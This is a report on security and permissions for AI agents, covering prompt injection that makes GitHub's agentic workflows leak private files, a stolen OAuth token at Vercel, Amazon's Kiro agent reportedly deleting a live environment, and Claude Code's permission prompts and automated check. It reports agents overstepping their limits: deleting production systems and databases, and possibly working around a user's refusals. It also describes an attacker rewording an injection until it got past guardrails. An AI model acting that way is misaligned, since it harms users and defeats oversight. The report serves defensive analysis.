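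Withdrawing the first two tokens doesn't undo the exposure, because what the agent has already read stays in its working memory. Parkinson and colleagues, who propose charging an agent for extra access, therefore apply the rule to all the access the agent has had since the session began. In their example, an agent reads private code, loses that access, and still can't open a public pull request 15 minutes later. They admit that this blocks legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project. A new session doesn't help if the agent has to read the same private code again, so the owner must approve an exception or arrange for a cleaned copy.

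The rule prevents leaks better than it prevents damage. An agent that reads strangers' issues and can rewrite a public repository has only two of the three properties, yet an instruction planted in an issue could make it ruin the code. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database without being prompted by a stranger's text. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also ban certain operations outright, such as deleting a repository. Microsoft (2026) is stricter about GitHub workflows. It treats a workflow that processes untrusted content as high-risk if it also has any one of secrets, tools for reading files or an outside channel.

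Microsoft's researchers have seen attempts at such prompt injection attacks outside the laboratory, in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. One attacker put the instruction in a comment that GitHub does not display but that remains in the raw text the model reads.

### The same leak in GitHub's own product

In the 2025 demonstration, the user connected an outside agent to GitHub. GitHub has since launched Agentic Workflows, which run an agent inside GitHub's own automation system. A team writes instructions in plain language, and the agent starts in response to events in a repository, such as a new issue. No person approves the agent's actions first, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026).

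*GitLost* reported in July 2026 that a stranger could use such a workflow to get private files. Its author, Sasi Levi, works for Noma, which sells security for AI agents. His test workflow ran whenever someone assigned an issue. It read the issue, could post a comment in reply, and had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Levi planted an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive, and the agent fetched an introductory file from a private repository and posted it in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi tried variations until a small change of wording got past them.

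The configuration had all three parts of the trifecta, but one of them was not there by default. GitHub's documentation says that an agent can normally read only its own repository and public ones, and its FAQ says that a team has to add a personal access token with wider access to let the agent read others. Levi's test shows how a workflow with that extra token can fail, but not how many teams use such a workflow.

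When the finding came out, GitHub had not replied to the technology site The Register, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. It also had not added a warning about sharing keys between repositories, which Noma had proposed for the documentation. Forkast reports that GitHub later updated the documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration, but issued no security advisory or public statement. Kiteworks, in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, also mentions the update and adds that Noma considers the design flaw unfixed.

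GitHub has a better defence than Railway had, since the narrow setting existed and was the default. But in March, GitHub's own *Under the hood* (2026) had already warned that an agent under an attacker's influence could put secrets into public issues, pull requests and comments. The first protection it described, isolating the agent and restricting its internet access, does not stop a leak through a comment that the workflow is supposed to post. GitHub could easily have shown teams a warning when they added the extra token.

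Teams can now remove parts of the trifecta by configuration. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains two settings, one that limits the repositories an agent can access and another that hides content below a chosen level of trust. Both can only narrow what the workflow's token allows. The first would have kept Levi's agent out of the private repository. The second suits a team that wants to sort issues filed by trusted contributors, but it's little use for handling issues from the public.

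By November 2026, GitHub had made Agentic Workflows generally available, with agents that can only read by default and separate jobs that do the writing. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), these protections do not cover workflows where a team adds custom jobs or grants direct write permissions. Even when a separate job posts a comment, the comment may still be unsafe if the agent supplies its text. A team that wants to answer strangers' questions from private records needs all three parts of the trifecta, and no choice of token can remove one without ending the service. A person or some other safeguard would have to check each answer before it goes out.

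## Access inside companies: the "Allow all" consent at Vercel and the Kiro outage at Amazon

A programmer who creates a GitHub token can see what it allows by reading the form. An employee who connects an agent to a company account usually just presses a button on a consent screen, which gives the agent's vendor a token that the employee never sees. At Vercel in 2026, an attacker used a token that an employee had granted this way. At Amazon a few months earlier, the company's own agent worked with an engineer's permissions and reportedly deleted a live service.

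### From the consent screen to a stored token

Suppose an employee wants an AI tool to turn her meeting notes into slides. She chooses to connect her Google account, and the tool sends her browser to Google with a list of the scopes it wants. Google checks that she is signed in, shows her the list and asks for her consent. If she agrees, Google sends her browser back to the tool with a one-time code, which the tool's server exchanges for tokens. Agarwal (2026), in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*, explains that Google ties these tokens to that tool, which stores them on its server so it can call Google later.

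The app usually gets two tokens. The access token gives it access to the data and expires soon, often within an hour. The refresh token lets the app get a new access token without asking her again, so the app can still read her files next month, when she may have forgotten she ever tried it, unless somebody revokes its access. Agent vendors have a good reason to want this, because an agent may keep working for hours after the user closes the window.

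A thief who copies the tokens from the tool's server also bypasses the login, where Google may ask for her password and a code from her phone. He may need the app's own secret to use the refresh token, but the app probably keeps that on its servers too.

A company can limit which apps its employees can give access to their work accounts. Google, for example, lets an administrator decide which outside apps employees can connect and which data those apps can request. If the administrator blocks every unreviewed app, employees have to wait for a review, and many won't. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports a survey by Delinea, an identity security vendor, in which 76% of employees admitted they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. A technical block is harder to bypass than a written policy, but an employee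 can still copy a document into a personal account.

### How an office tool led to Vercel's customers

Vercel hosts websites and other software for companies. In June 2025, Context.ai, an AI company, released an office suite in which agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. The agents could also act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026).

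In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its servers on Amazon's cloud. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, warned one customer, and shut down the servers and the office suite. In April it learned, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken the OAuth tokens of some of the suite's users. Somebody had used one of those tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, the Google services its staff use for work.

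Vercel (2026) describes the rest in a bulletin first published on 19 April. The attacker took over the employee's Google account and used it to get into their Vercel account. From there the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and read some of its customers' *environment variables*, the settings that a program loads when it starts. Neither company explains how control of the Google account gave access to the Vercel account. The attacker may have needed no further break-in, since many services let people sign in with Google or through an emailed link.

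Vercel calls the stolen variables "non-sensitive", but this means only that customers had not marked them as sensitive. Vercel's systems could therefore decrypt them into readable text. Customers often keep database passwords and tokens in such variables, and Vercel told them to treat those values as exposed and replace them. Vercel already offered a protected kind of variable, but customers had to choose it. The company says it has since been working on stronger defaults.

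An employee's consent to an office tool thus gave a thief a route to other companies' passwords. Nobody could have seen this route from the scopes on the consent screen alone, because access can expose credentials that grant further access. The attack didn't require an agent to misbehave or anyone to inject a prompt. The suite's agents needed lasting access to do their work, and Context.ai's servers held that access for hundreds of users across many organisations.

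The number of customers affected is unknown. Vercel first identified "a limited subset" and later found a few more accounts. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a seller using the name ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and asked $2 million for the data. Vercel says it found no tampering with the software packages it publishes, and it declared the incident closed on 16 October.

Accounts disagree about when the attack began. In April, the security company Trend Micro put the start at about June 2024, a year before Context.ai released the suite. A later version of Trend Micro's analysis starts with a malware infection at Context.ai in about February 2026. Context.ai's statement mentions only the intrusion it found in March, and Vercel's bulletin gives no start date.

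### What the employee, Vercel, Context.ai and Google controlled

| Party | What it controlled |
|---|---|
| The employee | Which account to connect, and whether to agree |
| Vercel's administrators | Which outside apps employees could connect to company data |
| Context.ai | Which scopes to request, how to store the tokens and when to revoke them |
| Google | Which scopes exist, what the consent screen shows and which controls administrators get |

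Context.ai and Vercel each focus on what the other controlled, and both may be right. Context.ai says that Vercel was not its customer and that Vercel's OAuth settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad permissions. Vercel traces the attack to Context.ai, calls the attacker "highly sophisticated" and does not mention its own OAuth settings.

The phrase "Allow All" also makes the employee seem more responsible for the choice than is fair. According to Agarwal, the employee granted all the permissions the tool requested, but Context.ai decided what to request. Neither company has listed the scopes in its bulletin, so outsiders cannot tell how many the suite needed. Google offers a narrow scope for Drive that covers only files the app created or the user opened with it. That could be enough for much of what a slide-making program does. But Context.ai was selling agents that act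 across a user's applications, and a product that broad will request broad access.

Context.ai had another chance to protect its users in March, by revoking their tokens. Shutting down the servers did not cancel any tokens that the intruder had already copied, because Google accepts a token until it expires or someone revokes it. Context.ai was closing the product anyway, so revoking every token would have inconvenienced hardly anyone. Its statement doesn't mention doing so. Neither company has said when the thief used the token, so we don't know whether revocation would have come in time.

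Vercel's administrators could have stopped the attack earliest and most reliably by blocking unreviewed apps. They could probably also have found the suite after the employee connected it, since Vercel's bulletin asks administrators at other companies to check for it. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* calls the incident predictable and says the attackers exploited a "definition gap". Companies normally review a supplier before signing a contract. Vercel had no contract with Context.ai, so such a review would not have covered Context.ai, even though it held a token for Vercel's Google Workspace.

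The case against the employee is weaker. The employee may well have been careless to use a work account for an unapproved tool, but could not inspect Context.ai's servers, and the company's settings allowed the request. A mistake by one employee should not be enough to put customers' passwords at risk.

### The deletion of a live service at Amazon

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud business what they are spending, stopped working in one of Amazon's two cloud regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was involved.

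Four people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. An environment is the software and settings on which a service runs. Developers often delete and rebuild a broken test environment, which does no harm because no customer is using it. In this case the interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours.

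Amazon confirmed the interruption but rejected the explanation, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited and said that no customers had contacted it about the interruption, but its statement doesn't give a duration or describe what Kiro did. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the event had interrupted a feature for managing costs.

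The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. The December outage is therefore better documented, although the public still knows about Kiro's decision only from unnamed sources.

Amazon and the newspaper disagree less about access than their headlines suggest. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions, so the agent had the engineer's excess access too. It also reported that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require.

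### Whether the access or the AI was at fault

Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the outage. A role is the set of permissions that AWS assigns to a person or program. If Kiro's role had not allowed it to delete the environment, the attempt would have failed with an error message, whether or not the decision to delete was a good one.

But Amazon also argues that the AI made no difference, because the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. That is surely true, but it shows only that such an accident is possible without an agent. If *p* is the chance that whoever holds an unneeded permission will misuse it during a task, and *L* is the resulting loss, the expected loss from that permission is *p* × *L*. Correcting the role reduces *p* to zero for everyone, but until then *p* may differ between an engineer and an agent.

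Engineers and AI agents with similar access probably make mistakes at different rates, because an engineer who finds that she can delete a live service will usually hesitate, while an agent may try deletion as another way to finish its task. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That statement would be more convincing if Amazon had published how often its engineers and its agents make such mistakes with similar access.

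The repairs also suggest a wider problem than one faulty role. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, so a second person must now approve anyone's access to live systems. The Decoder finds such measures hard to reconcile with the claim that the outage was simply user error. That goes a little far, since companies also add checks after purely human mistakes. Still, if Amazon normally required a second approval and this work went ahead without one, the fault lay partly in how AWS had added its agents to an existing process.

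Amazon still sees access as what it needs to control. In March 2026, after outages in its retail business, it told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI and none involved AI-written code. It added that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes.

"User error" is an odd phrase in any case, because Amazon supplied the agent, ran the platform, deployed the agent on its own systems and employed the person who used it. A vendor that blames the user usually means that a customer misused the product. Here, blaming the user protects Kiro, which Amazon sells, and puts the fault on Amazon's own engineer or whoever set up the role. Amazon's leadership had also set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A company that presses its engineers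 to use an agent should expect to check what their roles allow it to do.

Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users configure it otherwise. No published account establishes whether Kiro asked before this deletion or whether the engineer had turned off these requests.

### An employee's access or an identity for the agent

The Vercel employee and the Amazon engineer both handed over access that their companies had given to them. Advisers disagree about whether agents should inherit a person's access. IDC (2026), a market research firm, recommends that agents inherit the user's permissions instead of holding broad access of their own. Michael Scott, the security chief of the data company Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that an agent is a lower-trust identity and should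 not automatically receive everything its user can access.

IDC worries about a shared agent that lets a junior employee see too much, while Scott worries about an agent that finds unexpected uses for a senior person's access. A company can guard against both by giving the agent its own identity and limiting each request to what the user may do. The agent then has only the permissions in *U* ∩ *R*, where *U* is the set the user holds and *R* is the set granted to the agent.

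The office agent with five regular tasks had a fixed grant of 16 permissions. Suppose an office manager has collected 60 permissions in eight years at the company, including 10 of those 16. She asks the agent to arrange a meeting, which needs four permissions that she holds.

| Arrangement | Permissions the agent can use | Permissions it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| It inherits her access | 60 | 56 |
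| It has its own identity | 16 | 12 |
| It has its own identity, limited by hers | 10 | 6 |

The overlap is never larger than either set, but it still contains more than the task needs. To apply it, the service must also know whom the agent is acting for and check both sets at every request. This gets harder when one agent hands work to another. Scott thinks the next agent should get only the access its part of the work requires. He warns that if a log shows only that a service account (an account made for software) opened a sensitive file, readers can't tell from it who authorised this or why.

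At Amazon, a separate identity for Kiro without permission to delete production environments would have prevented the reported deletion, however much access the engineer had. A separate identity would have helped Vercel less, because an administrator has to create it and nobody asked Vercel's administrators about Context.ai's suite. A company has to control who can consent to an agent's access before it can give its agents identities of their own.

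### What each arrangement costs to run

Letting an agent inherit an employee's access takes almost no work at first but creates more later. If the agent's actions appear in the logs under the employee's name, investigators have to work out which of the two did what. When she changes jobs, somebody has to find out which agents depend on her account before closing it.

With a separate identity, most of the work comes at the start. Somebody has to create it, choose its permissions and name an owner who will review and eventually delete it. Immuta reviews each agent that its employees build before they can publish it, and reviews new integrations too. It also pays for a platform on which to run the agents and for staff training. Scott doesn't say what all this costs, but a rough sum shows how the labour grows. If a company has 200 agents, and each takes two hours to set up and half an hour to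 review every quarter, the first year requires

200 × (2 + 4 × 0.5) = 800 hours,

or nearly half of one person's working year. That leaves out the time employees spend waiting for approval.

Many companies say they do at least part of this. In a vendor-sponsored survey reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 54.5% of respondents required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the rule, while 32.2% required one but did not enforce the rule consistently. Defined owners seem to be less common. In a survey from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, only 15% of organisations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had one.

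An agent with its own identity and no owner is in one respect worse than an agent that borrows an employee's account. The company will probably close the employee's account when she leaves, but no similar event prompts it to close an unowned identity. Infosecurity Magazine reports that companies had paused or ended 30% of their agent pilots, and that many had not cleaned up afterwards, although the agents had credentials and access to production.

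Short-lived credentials remove some of this danger because they expire even if nobody remembers to revoke them. When a job begins, the agent's software proves its identity to an issuing service and receives a token that lasts, say, an hour. If the job runs longer, the software has to request another token, and the service can refuse.

How much short-lived access tokens help depends on where the credentials for renewing them are kept. Even if every Google access token on Context.ai's servers expired within the hour, a thief who also took the refresh tokens and the app's secret could keep obtaining new ones. To prevent this, the company has to keep the service that issues tokens off the agent vendor's servers. Expiry would not have helped at Amazon, where Kiro reportedly deleted the environment while its access was still valid.

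Expiry also causes failures. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) quotes a network administrator whose company had a major outage because an agent was using an expired credential and nobody knew. In the survey it reports, 38% of respondents said that credential problems with non-human identities, such as expired or revoked credentials, had caused disruptions, outages or delays at their company. Fewer, 27%, reported a security incident or breach from non-human identities with too much access. These identities include ordinary scripts as well as agents, and a breach may do far more harm than a delay. But the figures help explain why staff leave access switched on. Problems from too little access are common and felt immediately, and the person who set the expiry date often gets the complaint.

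### Two surveys of staff and decision-makers

1Password, which sells a product for managing the access of people and agents, commissioned that survey of 1,000 full-time US employees at firms with at least 250 employees. Half of the respondents worked in IT or security, and half were developers or engineers. They answered online between 26 May and 3 June 2026. Among the developers, 40% gave agents access that stayed in place after the task. Although 65% of developers said their employer expected or encouraged them to use agents, only 33% said they had a secure way to do so.

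Atwell also reports that agents at 41% of the organisations reach data nobody approved them to access. This figure deserves less trust, because 71% of the same respondents said they could not fully see which agents use credentials. Atwell concedes that nobody can offer more than a best guess about what agents are accessing.

Illumio, which sells software for limiting the connections between a company's systems, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 70% said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent change a production environment without anyone checking its work, which is roughly what the Financial Times' sources described at Amazon.

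In Illumio's survey, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The gap is a warning about such surveys, because people rate their own competence more generously when a question is broad than when it is precise.

Illumio also asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI. Explicitly defining what an agent may do came last, chosen by about a quarter, while instructions and constraints built into the AI ranked near the top. Illumio sells containment and benefits if readers find this alarming. Because respondents could name only two controls, the other three-quarters may still set limits. The ranking is still worrying because instructions like those at PocketOS work only when the model follows them.

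### Whom companies hold accountable

1Password asked who is in practice "ultimately held accountable" for the actions of AI agents at the respondent's company.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Team or department leadership | 24% |
| The person using the agent | 19% |
| The company's leadership | 17% |
| The security team | 13% |
| The agent itself | 5% |

Atwell doesn't break down the remaining 22%. She concludes that there is no consensus, but the table alone doesn't show confusion, since companies can have clear rules that differ from one another. The answers to the next question, about who *should* be accountable, are more informative, because 65% chose someone other than the person they had just named. Atwell doesn't report whom they chose, so the result shows dissatisfaction but not who respondents think should bear the burden.

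In a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, 92% said their accountability for insider incidents, a category in which most of them include AI agents, had grown during the year, and 69% worried about their own liability, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). But in a survey of executives by WitnessAI (2026), another security vendor, only 15% named the security chief or security department as primarily responsible for managing AI risk, while 30% named the chief information officer or IT leader. The surveys asked different questions, but a security chief could reasonably worry about answering for access that other departments granted.

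In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, Jason Meller, a 1Password executive, says responsibility lies with whoever authorised the agent's access, "regardless of who was typing the prompts". The article adds that 1Password is building a service to record who authorised each credential. His rule is useful because it holds responsible someone who could have granted less access. At Amazon, that is whoever set up the role. At Vercel, it is less clear, because the employee agreed to the request and an administrator's settings allowed that consent to take effect. Holding only the employee responsible would blame the person with the least information.

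Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara would hold the business leader who approved the agent accountable, with the security chief answerable for the limits on its access. Vercel may have had no such leader, since an employee apparently just signed up for Context.ai. Nandakumara also says that "the vendor is never the answer", and cites regulators and courts. But whatever the law provides, a vendor can help prevent harm. Context.ai chose the scopes it requested and kept the tokens that the thief took.

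Nandakumara is more convincing about why companies leave agents with broad access. He says it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Companies therefore put off setting limits until they understand the agent better, and "that day rarely comes". He advises them to write down the three or four things an agent needs to do and restrict it to those. This is sensible for an agent that issues invoices, but an engineer who uses Kiro to fix whatever has just broken would have to rewrite the list every day.

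## Asking the user to approve each action: Claude Code's permission prompts

If nobody can list in advance what an agent will need, the agent can ask for permission as it works. The engineer who uses it to fix whatever has just broken can then answer each request as it comes up instead of rewriting a list every day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026. It could read a project's files freely, but before most actions that edited a file, ran a command or used the network, it stopped and showed the user a *permission prompt*, a request to allow or refuse that one action.

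Asking the user to approve each action comes close to least privilege in theory. The agent gets each permission when it needs it, for one use, from the person who knows the task. But the protection depends on how carefully the user reads each prompt, and there may be dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day.

### Prompts, allow rules, a sandbox and bypass mode

Claude Code has long offered ways to see fewer prompts. An *allow rule*, which a user can write into a settings file, lets the agent run a certain kind of command without asking. Clicking "don't ask again" at a prompt has much the same effect. A *sandbox* restricts the agent's commands to the files and network addresses that the user has opened to them. The `--dangerously-skip-permissions` setting, or bypass mode, turns the prompts off.

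| Arrangement | What stops a harmful action | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The user, if she notices it | An answer to every request |
| Allow rules | Nothing, if the command matches a rule | Little, unless somebody reviews old rules |
| Sandbox | Isolation from other files and the network | New settings for each new kind of work |
| Bypass mode | Almost nothing | None |

Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the sandbox safe but high-maintenance, because any job that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. It also says bypass mode offers no protection. That is slightly too harsh, since Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, explains that a user's rules forbidding particular actions still apply in that mode, though someone has to write them first.

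A sandbox is the only one of the four that takes authority away from the agent. If the agent at PocketOS had run its commands in a sandbox that blocked Railway's address, its deletion request would never have left the computer. But a developer who wants an agent to publish a new version of a website on Railway has to allow that address, which also lets deletion requests through.

A sandbox can also reduce demands on the user's attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, cites Anthropic's finding that letting sandboxed commands run without approval cut prompts by 84%. The survey warns that this works only if the user has set up the sandbox correctly, and that allow rules silently widen what she trusts.

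### How often users approve

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company doesn't explain the rise.

Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be true, but the rate alone can't prove it. If one action in a hundred is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user approves 99% of prompts and a user who never reads them approves 100%, both above 97%.

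The same article reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users evidently read the plans, but they may reject one because they prefer a different design, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they spot danger. The presentation also differs. A plan describes the proposed work in words, while *Reframing LLM Agent Security* notes that the typical approval prompt shows a raw command on a single line.

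The settings files are better evidence, because they show that many users had arranged not to see the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for the shell, the text interface through which programs and programmers run commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Across all users, 62% had at some time used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

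### Why `Bash(python:*)` allows nearly anything

The rule `Bash(python:*)` lets Claude Code run, without asking, any shell command that begins with `python`. A programmer might well add it after approving the same test script for the tenth time. But Python is a general-purpose language, so the rule also allows programs that delete any file the user can delete, or that read a password and send it to a stranger. The agent can write such a program itself just before running it.

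The agent at PocketOS sent its deletion request with `curl`, which this rule doesn't cover, but the rule would have allowed a few lines of Python that sent the same request. An allow rule for a code formatter is far narrower, because a formatter only changes the layout of code.

Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% have allow rules for interpreters, the programs that run code in languages such as Python. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with an allow rule. If they are shares of all users, 48% let the agent do almost anything without asking, and almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of users with an allow rule, the figure is about 24% of all users. Either way, allow rules had in effect turned off the prompts for many people.

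A single prompt can be just as opaque. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so a user could read the prompt carefully and still not know what she was approving.

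### The study of 1,053 testers

To test whether people catch dangerous actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code in an environment made for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, a single permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, a second model that reviews the agent's actions.

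The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic adds that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved and allowed 6 that a person refused. The testers and the check must therefore have agreed on stopping 137 commands (937 − 800, or 143 − 6) and allowing 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
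| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Combining the two would have added little, as the second row shows. If these testers had also reviewed everything the check let through, the total caught would have risen only from 937 to 943. They saw many prompts, though, and a person who sees a few a day might do better.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This decline is approval fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say how the study chose when to show the dangerous prompt, so some of the decline could reflect differences between testers who reached 50 prompts and those who didn't.

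But fatigue explains only part of the failure, because the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have seen no reason to care. Reducing the number of prompts alone would not fix either problem.

The second possibility is the study's main weakness. The testers had no project of their own at risk and could reasonably assume that nothing they approved would hurt anyone. An engineer working on her company's live database has more reason to look at what she approves, so the 13.6% probably understates how well a careful professional does at her own job. Nobody knows by how much, but she would have to do more than six times as well to match the check.

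Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product and used the result to justify changing it. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so readers can't tell whether they were the kinds the check's makers had in mind, on which it would naturally do well. The study also counted only dangerous commands, so a check that refused every request would have scored 100%. To judge the check, readers also need to know how often it blocks harmless work.

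### People with fewer and plainer prompts

People did much better in an independent study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the task required, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who approved or refused each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

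That is more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers, but the two tasks were very different. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, each written in plain language and showing the recipient or the amount. More than a third of the prompts were for overreaching actions, so participants didn't have to find one bad command among dozens of good ones. The result suggests that clear and infrequent prompts can work much better than Claude Code's did, though participants still approved two in five overreaching actions.

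In a second group, a model approved the actions it judged safe and referred the rest to the user. It referred all 7 overreaching actions, and the participants approved 46% of them. These approvals weren't necessarily mistakes. Most people in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, and someone who knowingly approves that call has arguably extended the task. Some participants let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, which is harder to defend.

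A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. It blocked the least, stopping 97 of 245 overreaching actions (40%). The rules themselves did little harm, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133 at a prompt. Yan recruited some extra people for this group alone, so the comparison isn't fully randomized, but the participants' choices show how reluctant people are to settle permissions beforehand.

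Programmers rate their own attention more highly. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Respondents probably overstated how careful they were.

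Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat a user's repeated approvals as a lasting preference, which is useful guidance for designing allow rules. Someone who has approved the same request 20 times may be tired or late for a deadline. The researchers also suggest that a prompt should show whether the action can be undone. This information would have been useful at PocketOS, where the deletion took effect at once.

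Some users stop approving each action and watch the agent instead. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. Watching lets a user stop a slow mistake in the code halfway, but it is a poor safeguard against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

### Handing the decision to a second model

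To reduce approval fatigue, Claude Code's auto mode has a second model review actions that could do damage, instead of prompting the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature on 24 March as a preview for customers on its Team plan. If the second model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

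Auto mode also sets aside the broadest allow rules, such as `Bash(python:*)`, because they would let commands skip the check. Narrow rules still apply. If a user's settings file has many interpreter rules, switching to auto mode can therefore restore review of commands that her agent has been running unchecked for months.

According to the March post, among 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, or about 40. Among 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, it missed 17%, or about 9. With a sample that small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were actions that employees had refused, so the sample can't be used to tell whether the check or an attentive employee does better.

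In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the history of the code. The check had to infer the limits of the task from a few words of ordinary language, the same difficulty that stops people from writing narrow grants in advance. It may have done better on the August commands because they were clearly dangerous.

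Anthropic called the check a substantial improvement for people in bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

In August Anthropic added figures from real use. Among sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the study of testers because users had chosen their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Outside firms that Anthropic hired to attack the check found that it stopped most but not all attacks.

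Auto mode became available to all Claude Code users in July and became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Enterprise customers, and users who reached Claude Code through Anthropic's API or another company's cloud, still had to turn it on. By 2 December 2026, the documentation listed it as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code from version 2.1.283 onwards, regardless of plan. Users can still switch back to manual approval, and an administrator can set a different default for a whole company.

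### Whether refusing single actions is least privilege

Strictly speaking, auto mode does not apply least privilege, which limits what an agent is able to do. An agent in auto mode still has the authority to run any command the user can run and read any token she has left in a file. The automated check blocks some uses of that authority but does not reduce it. The same is true of permission prompts, except that a person decides what to block.

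The distinction has practical consequences. A token without permission to delete fails every time an agent tries to delete something. A check that misses 17% of overreaching actions gives the agent a fresh chance with each attempt. If an agent makes three such attempts, and the chances are independent, at least one gets through with probability

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 0.43.

The real figure is probably lower, because the check tends to give similar attempts the same result and the agent often turns to something harmless after a refusal. But it will not be zero. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and kept working. He couldn't tell whether it had found a legitimate alternative or a way around his refusals.

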